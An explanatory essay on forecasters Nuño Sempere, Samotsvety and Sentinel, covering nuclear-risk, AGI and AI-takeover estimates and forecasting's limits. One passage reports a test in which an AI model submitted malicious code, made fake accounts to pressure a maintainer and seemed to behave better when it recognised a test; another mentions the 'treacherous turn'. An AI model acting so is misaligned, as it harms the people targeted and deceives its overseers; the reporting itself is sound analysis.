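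Sempere built another base rate, for sudden jumps in technology, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each and judged that 19 had jumped well ahead of their earlier trend, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The research group AI Impacts had used a stricter standard, and he guessed that a third of his 12 would meet it, giving 4 in 50, which he rounds up to 10%. For AI he raised the figure to 30%, drawing on forecasting experience and admitting that he had no principled method. Because this adjustment tripled the estimate, the 30% depends more on his judgement than on the 50 technologies.

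A commenter thought the distinction between gradual progress and jumps was nearly useless, because almost any invention looks gradual if you search enough archives. The commenter preferred to ask whether an invention surprised the people who had to respond to it, as large ships would have surprised the Aztecs. Sempere replied with the example of radar, which improved in steps during the Second World War but fast enough to make Germany's submarines less effective. Another commenter disputed his suggestion that the language model GPT-3 was a jump, because its performance had followed a predicted trend.

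Samotsvety combines its members' individual estimates by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose five people say 3%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 91.5%. Without the two extremes, the odds are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.291, which converts back to a probability of 0.291/1.291, or about 23%. A plain average of all five would be 34%, because one person said 91.5%. Dropping the extremes limits the effect of a wild guess, but it can also discard the estimate of a member who knows something the others don't.

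### The nuclear risk to a Londoner

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people wondered whether to leave large cities. Between 6 and 10 March, eight forecasters, five of them from Samotsvety, estimated the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Samotsvety (2022) split the question into four steps and multiplied the answers. J. Peter Scoblic gave his own numbers on 26 March in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022). He researches nuclear strategy at the think tank New America and previously worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms treaty.

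| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% |
| Overall risk of death | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

The group's estimate was 24 in a million, with a range of 7 to 61. For someone with 50 years left to live, that risk shortens life by about ten hours on average, so the group did not recommend leaving. The estimate excludes the extremes. With them included, it was 3.1 in a million, with a range of 0.0001 to 112.5.

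Scoblic's total is about fifteen times higher, mostly because the two sides disagree about what would follow a nuclear exchange. They nearly agree on the chance of one. Scoblic pointed out that an 18% chance of a strike on London implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war already under way would stop short of it. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control such a war. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and a former head of US Strategic Command said that his annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The forecasters had also cited "new de-escalation methods", but they linked to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which dates from 1963.

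Yagudin and Sempere replied that their readers would leave early, which accounts for a factor of about three. That is fair for those readers, and Scoblic largely accepted it, but it makes the headline number a poor guide for other Londoners. If nobody got out in time, the group's figures would give 94 in a million.

They also thought Scoblic's base rate was too high. He had started from 0.38% a year for a US–Russian exchange, a plain average of several forecasts, and adjusted upwards. Using the geometric mean of odds instead gives 0.13%, and Scoblic agreed that this would lower his number somewhat.

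The forecasters had less success on escalation. They argued that total ignorance would mean giving each of four possible outcomes, from a one-off accident to a strike on London, a 25% chance rather than 50%. Scoblic asked why there should be four, since anyone could split "the war stays in Ukraine" into several smaller outcomes and make a strike on London look as unlikely as they wished. This objection seems right, and it means the 18% depends on the forecasters' judgement about a question on which specialists are divided. Scoblic also quoted the nuclear expert James Acton, who believes in probabilistic forecasting but said he could not estimate the chance of nuclear use even to the nearest factor of ten.

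In the comments under *Samotsvety nuclear risk forecasts* (2022), a reader argued that most nuclear risk comes from a few terrible months, so the risk in a month of crisis should be far above average. Yagudin answered that a hundredfold increase would make sense only if the invasion had been less than 1% likely beforehand, and he thought that kind of trouble had been much more likely. Lifland first gave a 20% chance that the estimate was ten times too low and a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. The reader calculated that the average risk, which is the number to use when deciding whether to leave London, would then be nearly eight times the published figure (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75). Lifland then cut those chances to about 10% and 0.5%, which would still make the average roughly double the published figure.

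In October 2022 the group forecast nuclear risk again, this time starting with the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of that at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year, with members' one-year estimates ranging from 0.5% to 42%. Multiplying the probabilities of each step leading to a strike on London gave about a 0.02% chance, up from 0.012% in March. When the forecasters estimated the London risk directly, they gave 0.066%, about three times as high. Sempere gave more weight to the multiplied figure and considered a threefold gap normal for such unlikely events. The next day, the group corrected an error in how it had combined the forecasts.

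Sempere was uneasy about how far his view had moved. A forecaster whose estimate shifts a long way in one direction after new events may not have allowed enough for surprises beforehand, and Sempere thought the group should perhaps stay closer to 50%. A former senior US official had earlier told him there was a 20% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Sempere had thought this too high, and now regretted not giving it more weight.

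Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year, but this is weak evidence about who was right. Samotsvety had given non-use an 84% chance, and someone who put the risk of use at 5% would have given it 95%. In *Ukraine Post #8*, Zvi thought scoring rules and bets were essentially useless for such questions and advised judging the reasoning instead.

### AI takeover by 2100

In September 2022 Lifland surveyed eleven members, himself and Sempere included, about AI. The FTX Foundation had asked for some of the numbers. It defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly as AI that changes the world as much as cheap machines able to replace all human labour would. The results that Samotsvety published were:

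| Question | All eleven | Five not deeply involved in EA before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

"Misaligned" AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The takeover question assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI is advanced enough to attempt a takeover.

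Lifland looked at the five separately to check for in-group bias. They were slightly more confident than the whole group that AGI would arrive this century, but much less worried about what it would do. This is a small check, because the 14% rests on only three forecasts once the two extremes are dropped. The forecasters behind the 25% disagreed deeply, with answers from 3% to 91.5%. They gave no reasons for their numbers because they lacked the time. Most had read or at least skimmed a long report on the subject by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and about five had some background in AI. Lifland would give the aggregate more weight than one from superforecasters (people whom the company Good Judgment certifies for their accuracy), but less than the views of individuals with good judgement who had spent far longer on the question.

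In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050. Four months earlier, the group had given it a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Part of the change may come from a new definition of AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed human with access to experts, even when judges tried hard to unmask it. Samotsvety gave other reasons too, including more time spent using the latest systems. Some members still gave weight to Laplace's rule, but the group as a whole had moved towards thinking through AI progress year by year.

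### A tournament with far lower numbers

Other forecasters considered the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

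These figures are not directly comparable with Samotsvety's 25%, because AI could take control of the world and leave most people alive, and because the tournament's forecasts did not assume that humanity avoids other disasters first. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The AGI question in the tournament's closing survey had nearly the same wording as the FTX Foundation's, and superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety had given it 32% by 2042. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters also put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe at 38%.

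Neither group has a track record on questions like these. The tournament had more people and paid for good forecasts, though some participants complained of low-effort answers. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on AI, but they had chosen to take part, and some had come from a movement that worries about it. One early result went against the superforecasters, who expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $60 million.

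AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should use neither set of numbers. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a base rate, and no theory lets anyone calculate the probability the way physics does for asteroid impacts. A forecaster's good record can't make up for this. The essay imagines two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. Under the logarithmic score, which is harsher, it would take about a hundred million.

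This is a strong argument against treating Samotsvety's wins on INFER as a reason to trust its nuclear numbers, since the chance of a NATO–Russia exchange was far below 1%. The same argument applies to the 25% estimate for AI takeover. If the true chance were one in a thousand, the group's success in forecasting elections and invasions would not have revealed the mistake. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on AI risk, and without a number they will be acting on a guess that nobody has written down. AI as Normal Technology accepts forecasting as an academic exercise and as an aid to private decisions, but objects to governments imposing burdens on people because of guesses those people could reasonably reject.

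### The forecasts in late 2026

The timelines are easier to judge, and so far they look too slow. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Neither achievement meets the January 2023 definition, because an AI that excels at mathematics may still be recognizable as a machine in conversation. Samotsvety had foreseen this problem and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. On that reading, the 50% chance by 2041 looks too low, the 32% for 2042 looks worse, and the superforecasters' 13% by 2070 looks worst. This evidence doesn't test the 25% for takeover, since AI could arrive early and still be safe.

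As of May 2026, the newest post in Samotsvety's feed was from October 2024. In it, seven members estimated the chances that various catastrophes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade, partly to inform Sentinel's work. The group has not updated its 2022 AI takeover forecast. Its website still invites consulting requests, and Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* named its members as the judges of which organisation had the most intelligent AI model at the end of 2024.

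## Why does Sempere doubt very high estimates of AI risk, and what does Sentinel do?

Sempere's own estimate of AI risk was lower than Samotsvety's 25% for AI takeover. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), he gave about a 10% chance of "doom", which in this debate usually means human extinction or something nearly as bad. He also gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. If doom requires such systems, then by his estimates it follows in about a quarter of the cases where people can build them. He was arguing against people who put the risk at 70 or 80% or more, including one he had met at an EA event who said 96%.

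### Arguments against near-certainty

Some of Sempere's doubts concern how to interpret estimates built from many steps. Joe Carlsmith's report splits an AI catastrophe into stages and multiplies their probabilities, which tends to give a low answer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, had argued in a post that this method is biased. Small errors do compound, since six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. Sempere replied that a low answer may also mean that the outcome really does need many things to happen. For example, an AI could cause a large catastrophe without causing extinction. He wanted to give both explanations some weight, and he disliked the pressure in his social circle to treat Soares's post as settling the question.

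On the EA Forum, one commenter who found Soares convincing agreed that nobody should assume either structure without looking at the problem itself. Another pointed out that even if an AI has many routes to takeover, people have many ways to stop it, and some, such as cutting the power, would work against several routes at once.

Sempere was also unsure which worries about AI apply to deep learning, the method behind current AI. Many of the arguments he had absorbed came from people who pictured AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. The concepts he distrusted included alien values, a desire for world domination, self-improvement and the "treacherous turn", in which a system pretends to be well behaved until it is strong enough to stop. The commenter who defended Soares thought deep learning makes matters worse,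 because it produces systems whose inner workings nobody understands or can easily control.

Parts of that list look less doubtful now. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that AIs had mostly built their newest models, as Sentinel (2026) noted in a weekly brief. AI's share of the research at leading laboratories has kept growing. This is a form of self-improvement, but people still direct the work, so it is not the runaway loop described in older arguments.

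*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) also gives evidence of deception. It describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", though the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising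 the test. These results don't show a plan for world domination, but they are evidence that real systems can deceive strategically.

The incident fits another of Sempere's arguments. He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous and that AI will pass human ability if the field keeps improving. But he doubts that anyone can use reasoning about this extreme case to predict what will happen soon, and he expects dangers to appear first in weaker forms. The commenter answered that this is a reason to expect the danger later, and that extra years help only if people use them to make AI safe. That is a good answer to the question of whether AI will ever destroy humanity, but a delay does lower estimates of the risk by 2070.

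He also thought that AI might do most tasks as well as people and still change the world only about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with society adapting as it did to electricity. The commenter found the comparison weak because a steam engine cannot do science.

Sempere uses the land value tax to show how a tidy argument can fail. In theory the tax distorts nothing because nobody can make more or less land, but someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that can introduce inefficiency. He expects similar trouble when people use ideas like "AGI" to reason decades ahead.

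### Who makes the arguments

A small, intelligent community has spent years working out why AI is dangerous, and Sempere knew of no community that had put equal effort into the opposite case. People who think the idea is nonsense tend to leave and do something else, so the best sceptical arguments may never get written. A Samotsvety member whom he quotes compares the situation to Christian apologetics, in which full-time defenders of the faith have an answer to every common objection. The member admits that defenders of evolution also compiled answers to creationists, so the side with more answers can be right.

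The Forum commenter replied that unequal effort matters less now that the field is older, because even if one side puts in ten times the effort, its thousandth argument is worth much less than its tenth. Sempere's point is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one side wins every debate, but we can't use it to work out how far to lower an estimate.

He was also suspicious because people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to see AI as riskier. He had seen something similar at ESPR, a rationality camp where he once worked, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He thought that isolating people from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. An ESPR instructor pointed out that the camp had since separated from CFAR and tried to reduce the problem. Sempere says his reaction is personal and may not generalise.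 The commenter had been to two CFAR workshops and found neither dishonest, and thought that social pressure outside the community discourages belief in AI risk, because AI takeover sounds like science fiction.

Concern has since spread well beyond the Bay Area. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly warned of an immediate threat from AI, according to Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026). But they were warning about hacking and said little about extinction.

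### What he concedes, and how the numbers have aged

Sempere suggested that forecasters separate what a model says from how far they trust the model:

overall risk = P(model is right) × risk if right + P(model is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose an argument implies an 80% risk, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of being sound and puts the risk at 5% if it is unsound. The overall estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. This result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which can't be derived from the argument itself.

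A commenter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who put the risk near 5%, said that people with similar estimates had often already discounted the arguments in this way. Another reader asked why so many people settle on 5% and hardly anyone on 0.1%, and suspected that people say 5% when they mean "can't rule it out". The same question applies to Sempere's 10%, which he does not derive from any calculation.

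Sempere acknowledged other weaknesses in the post. He noted that writing down a feeling of unease can turn into rationalising it, and that much of the post attacks views he encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds. He also worried that he had made himself immune to other people's arguments, and listed things that could still change his mind, including his own experience with the best models and seeing whose predictions about AI come true. He still considered the risk important and thought the gap between his estimate and higher ones made little practical difference, though it made him somewhat keener on measures such as bunkers, which protect against many kinds of disaster.

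His 40% for feasibility now looks too low. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The record rose from about 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025 to 14.5 hours by late February 2026, although METR called the newer measurement extremely noisy. There are also still more than forty years until 2070. If he raised the 40% to 90% and changed nothing else, his 10% for doom would rise to about 22%. To avoid that, he would have to be more optimistic about what happens once such systems exist.

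Sempere's later statements are more about priorities than probabilities. In a 2024 history of Sentinel, he was still sceptical about AI doom and confident that AI would "eventually be a big deal", but much less sure what shape it would take. In early 2026, his newsletter called for work on AI resilience, which is consistent with his old estimate, since a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort.

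### Where forecasting struggles with AI

Later in 2023, Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* applied similar doubts to his own profession, forecasting. Forecasters improve by making predictions and checking them, but they can't check a prediction about 2050 for decades. Habits that win short-term contests may also fail over longer periods. If a pandemic has a 2% chance each year, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who always says 2% until a pandemic arrives, which takes 50 years on average. Even then, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 49 years without a pandemic and one year with one, the forecaster who said 2% has a total penalty of 1.96, against 2.00 for the one who said 0%.

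Philip Tetlock, whose research made forecasting tournaments popular, found in early work that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. But Sempere notes that experts in a later study had a Brier score of 0.07 when forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, which he calls not terrible.

Many AI forecasting questions also didn't inform any decision. Metaculus, for example, asked how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint server by 2030. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants, though he admits these make worse forecasting questions.

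Vague terms are also a problem. Misha Yagudin, who gave early input on the post, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing power per dollar is hard to measure, because if the chipmaker Nvidia invests in a startup that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, it is unclear what the startup paid. A group of overlapping questions can capture a fuzzy idea better than a single question, but it takes more effort and is dull to work on.

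Other questions resolve too late for rewards to encourage accuracy. Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize is worth less in a world of unimaginable wealth, so forecasters have a reason to bet against both outcomes. A forecast of high risk can also turn out wrong because people see it and act to reduce the risk.

Sempere worries most that the truth may not be among the possibilities forecasters consider. Bayesian reasoning, which shifts belief between hypotheses as evidence arrives, works only if the right hypothesis is among them from the start. For example, most people, including MIRI, did not foresee the rise of large language models.

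Sempere does not conclude that people should stop forecasting, since the alternatives may be worse. Scenario planning may assume even more about the future, and people using it may have no way to tell that every scenario is wrong. Following famous intellectuals could be worse still, although he would prefer a brilliant theorist on a good day to a forecasting platform. Funders could weight long-term forecasts by each forecaster's short-term accuracy, which he calls a "Faustian bargain" because short-term skill may not carry over to long-term questions. They could also track explicit hypotheses, or pay for a new kind of forecasting built around the decisions they face.

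### Sentinel

Sentinel came partly out of this pessimism. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Sempere reasons that nobody may be able to imagine the threats of several years from now, but that a team might spot one weeks or months ahead. He and Yagudin foresaw the 2022 invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they had not helped more people leave or prepare.

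Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had designed a more ambitious project called ALERT, which never got going. Sempere revived it in a cheaper form, with first donations from Leech, Joel Becker and Isaak Freeman and some money from his own consultancy. Most of ALERT's volunteer reservists dropped out in the handover. The plan was for a foresight team to watch for danger and an emergency response team to act on its warnings.

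The foresight team uses software to filter the news. Sempere's first version searched for keywords, passed the results to a language model and emailed the forecasters about anything urgent. Sentinel now processes millions of news items a week, and language models do the first sorting. The forecasters discuss what is left, write questions and publish their probabilities in a weekly brief, which Sempere originally considered a by-product. By June 2026 the brief had run to 108 issues, all free, according to Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*.

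Sentinel told a reader that its published figure is the geometric mean of its forecasters' estimates and that the range beside it runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, so the range is not a 90% interval. In that explanation, Sentinel did not specify whether it averages probabilities or odds, which can change the result a lot. For estimates of 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 50%.

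The AI questions in the briefs are narrower than "doom" and mostly resolve sooner. In April 2026 the forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They looked to three email worms from the early 2000s as precedents.

The emergency response team has done much less. Part of it met during and after Iran's 2024 strikes on Israel, with warnings a week ahead and a day ahead, but took no action. Sempere thought the exercise would help the team assemble faster next time. In mid-2026 Sentinel called the team "somewhat inactive", listed nine members and said it might hire someone to lead them. The foresight team had five people, including Sempere, who leads Sentinel with Rai Sur.

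Sentinel, a US non-profit, lists money among its bottlenecks. It received $10,000 in March 2024 and $85,000 that July, and its founders then proposed annual budgets of roughly $350,000 to $850,000.

### Forecasting the war with Iran

In early 2026 the team repeatedly estimated the chance that the US would strike Iran by the end of March:

| Date of brief | Forecast | Lowest to highest forecaster |
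|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 59% | 55–65% |
| 19 January | 34% | 20–70% |
| 26 January | 66% | 50–78% |
| 2 February | 52% | 40–70% |
| 16 February | 69% | 58–90% |
| 23 February | 66% | 55–75% |

The estimate dropped after Iran halted planned executions of protesters, then rose again as American forces moved into the region. The 16 February brief mistakenly gave a 48% chance of a strike before July, lower than the estimate for a strike before April. Any strike before April is also a strike before July, so the July probability must be at least as high.

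In *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* on 23 February, Sempere (2026) reported that forecasters put the chance of a US strike on Iran at 38% by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The US had gathered about three times as many aircraft as it had used against Iran the previous June, and F-22 fighters had arrived in Britain, as they had three or four days before the earlier strikes. The evidence against a strike was that Iran said the latest talks had produced agreement on "guiding principles", and another round was due that Thursday.

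Five days later, on Saturday 28 February, the US and Israel attacked. CFR's *War Spreads Across Middle East* (2026) confirms the attack and the reported death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. At the start of February, Sentinel had given a 31% chance that he would lose his position before April.

The six forecasts in the table average 0.39 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. By Sentinel's account, traders on Polymarket had put the chance at 20.5% when its own forecast was 66%. A forecast of 20.5% would have scored 1.26, so Sentinel clearly beat the market if the two questions had the same terms, which the brief does not specify. But Sentinel's 38% forecast for the same attack by the shorter deadline of 8 March scored 0.77, worse than a 50% forecast would have.

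The conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED also saw the danger before the attack, calling the risk of war "exceptionally high" and describing the largest American build-up in the region since 2003. Sentinel gave probabilities and dates, which are more useful to someone deciding whether to cancel a trip. Its colour code was less useful. The brief published five days before the war carried a green square, and Sempere admitted to a reader soon afterwards that the codes were "a bit undefined".

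### Accuracy, and what people still add

The briefs often mention successful forecasts. Sentinel's *CIA authorized to operate in Venezuela, Trump walks back China tariff threat* (2025) gave a 90% chance that the former US official John Bolton would be convicted, and he pleaded guilty in 2026. On 1 December 2025, Sentinel gave a 69% chance that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by the end of March, and US forces captured him in early January.

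Other forecasts did worse. In November, Sentinel (2025) put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, and no strike happened by then. On 25 May 2026, when suspected Ebola deaths in central Africa were just above 200, Sentinel (2026) gave a 90% interval of 870 to 18,000 for the total by the end of June. The count on 27 June was 360. The miss may be smaller than it looks, because the later figure appears to cover only confirmed cases and testing was limited.

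A few remembered hits and misses can't establish accuracy. When readers asked for calibration figures, which compare forecast probabilities with how often the events happened, Sempere linked to a note and said he could mention it in the next newsletter. Even good calibration would not be enough, because a forecaster who repeats the base rate every week can be perfectly calibrated without ever warning that an event has become more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

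There is even less evidence that the briefs change what people do. Sempere says people found Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts useful for decisions, but the one documented meeting of Sentinel's emergency team led to no action.

AI systems can now do much of the forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Software is therefore about as good as a small team of professionals on questions of that kind. It could also catch mistakes like the one of 16 February.

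Both sides in that comparison answered questions somebody had already written. Sentinel's forecasters have to notice odd news that might matter and turn it into a question, and Sempere says forecasting suffers most when nobody knows what to ask. Bots may learn to find these questions too, but somebody would still have to act on the warning, and Sentinel has the least to show for that part of its work so far.
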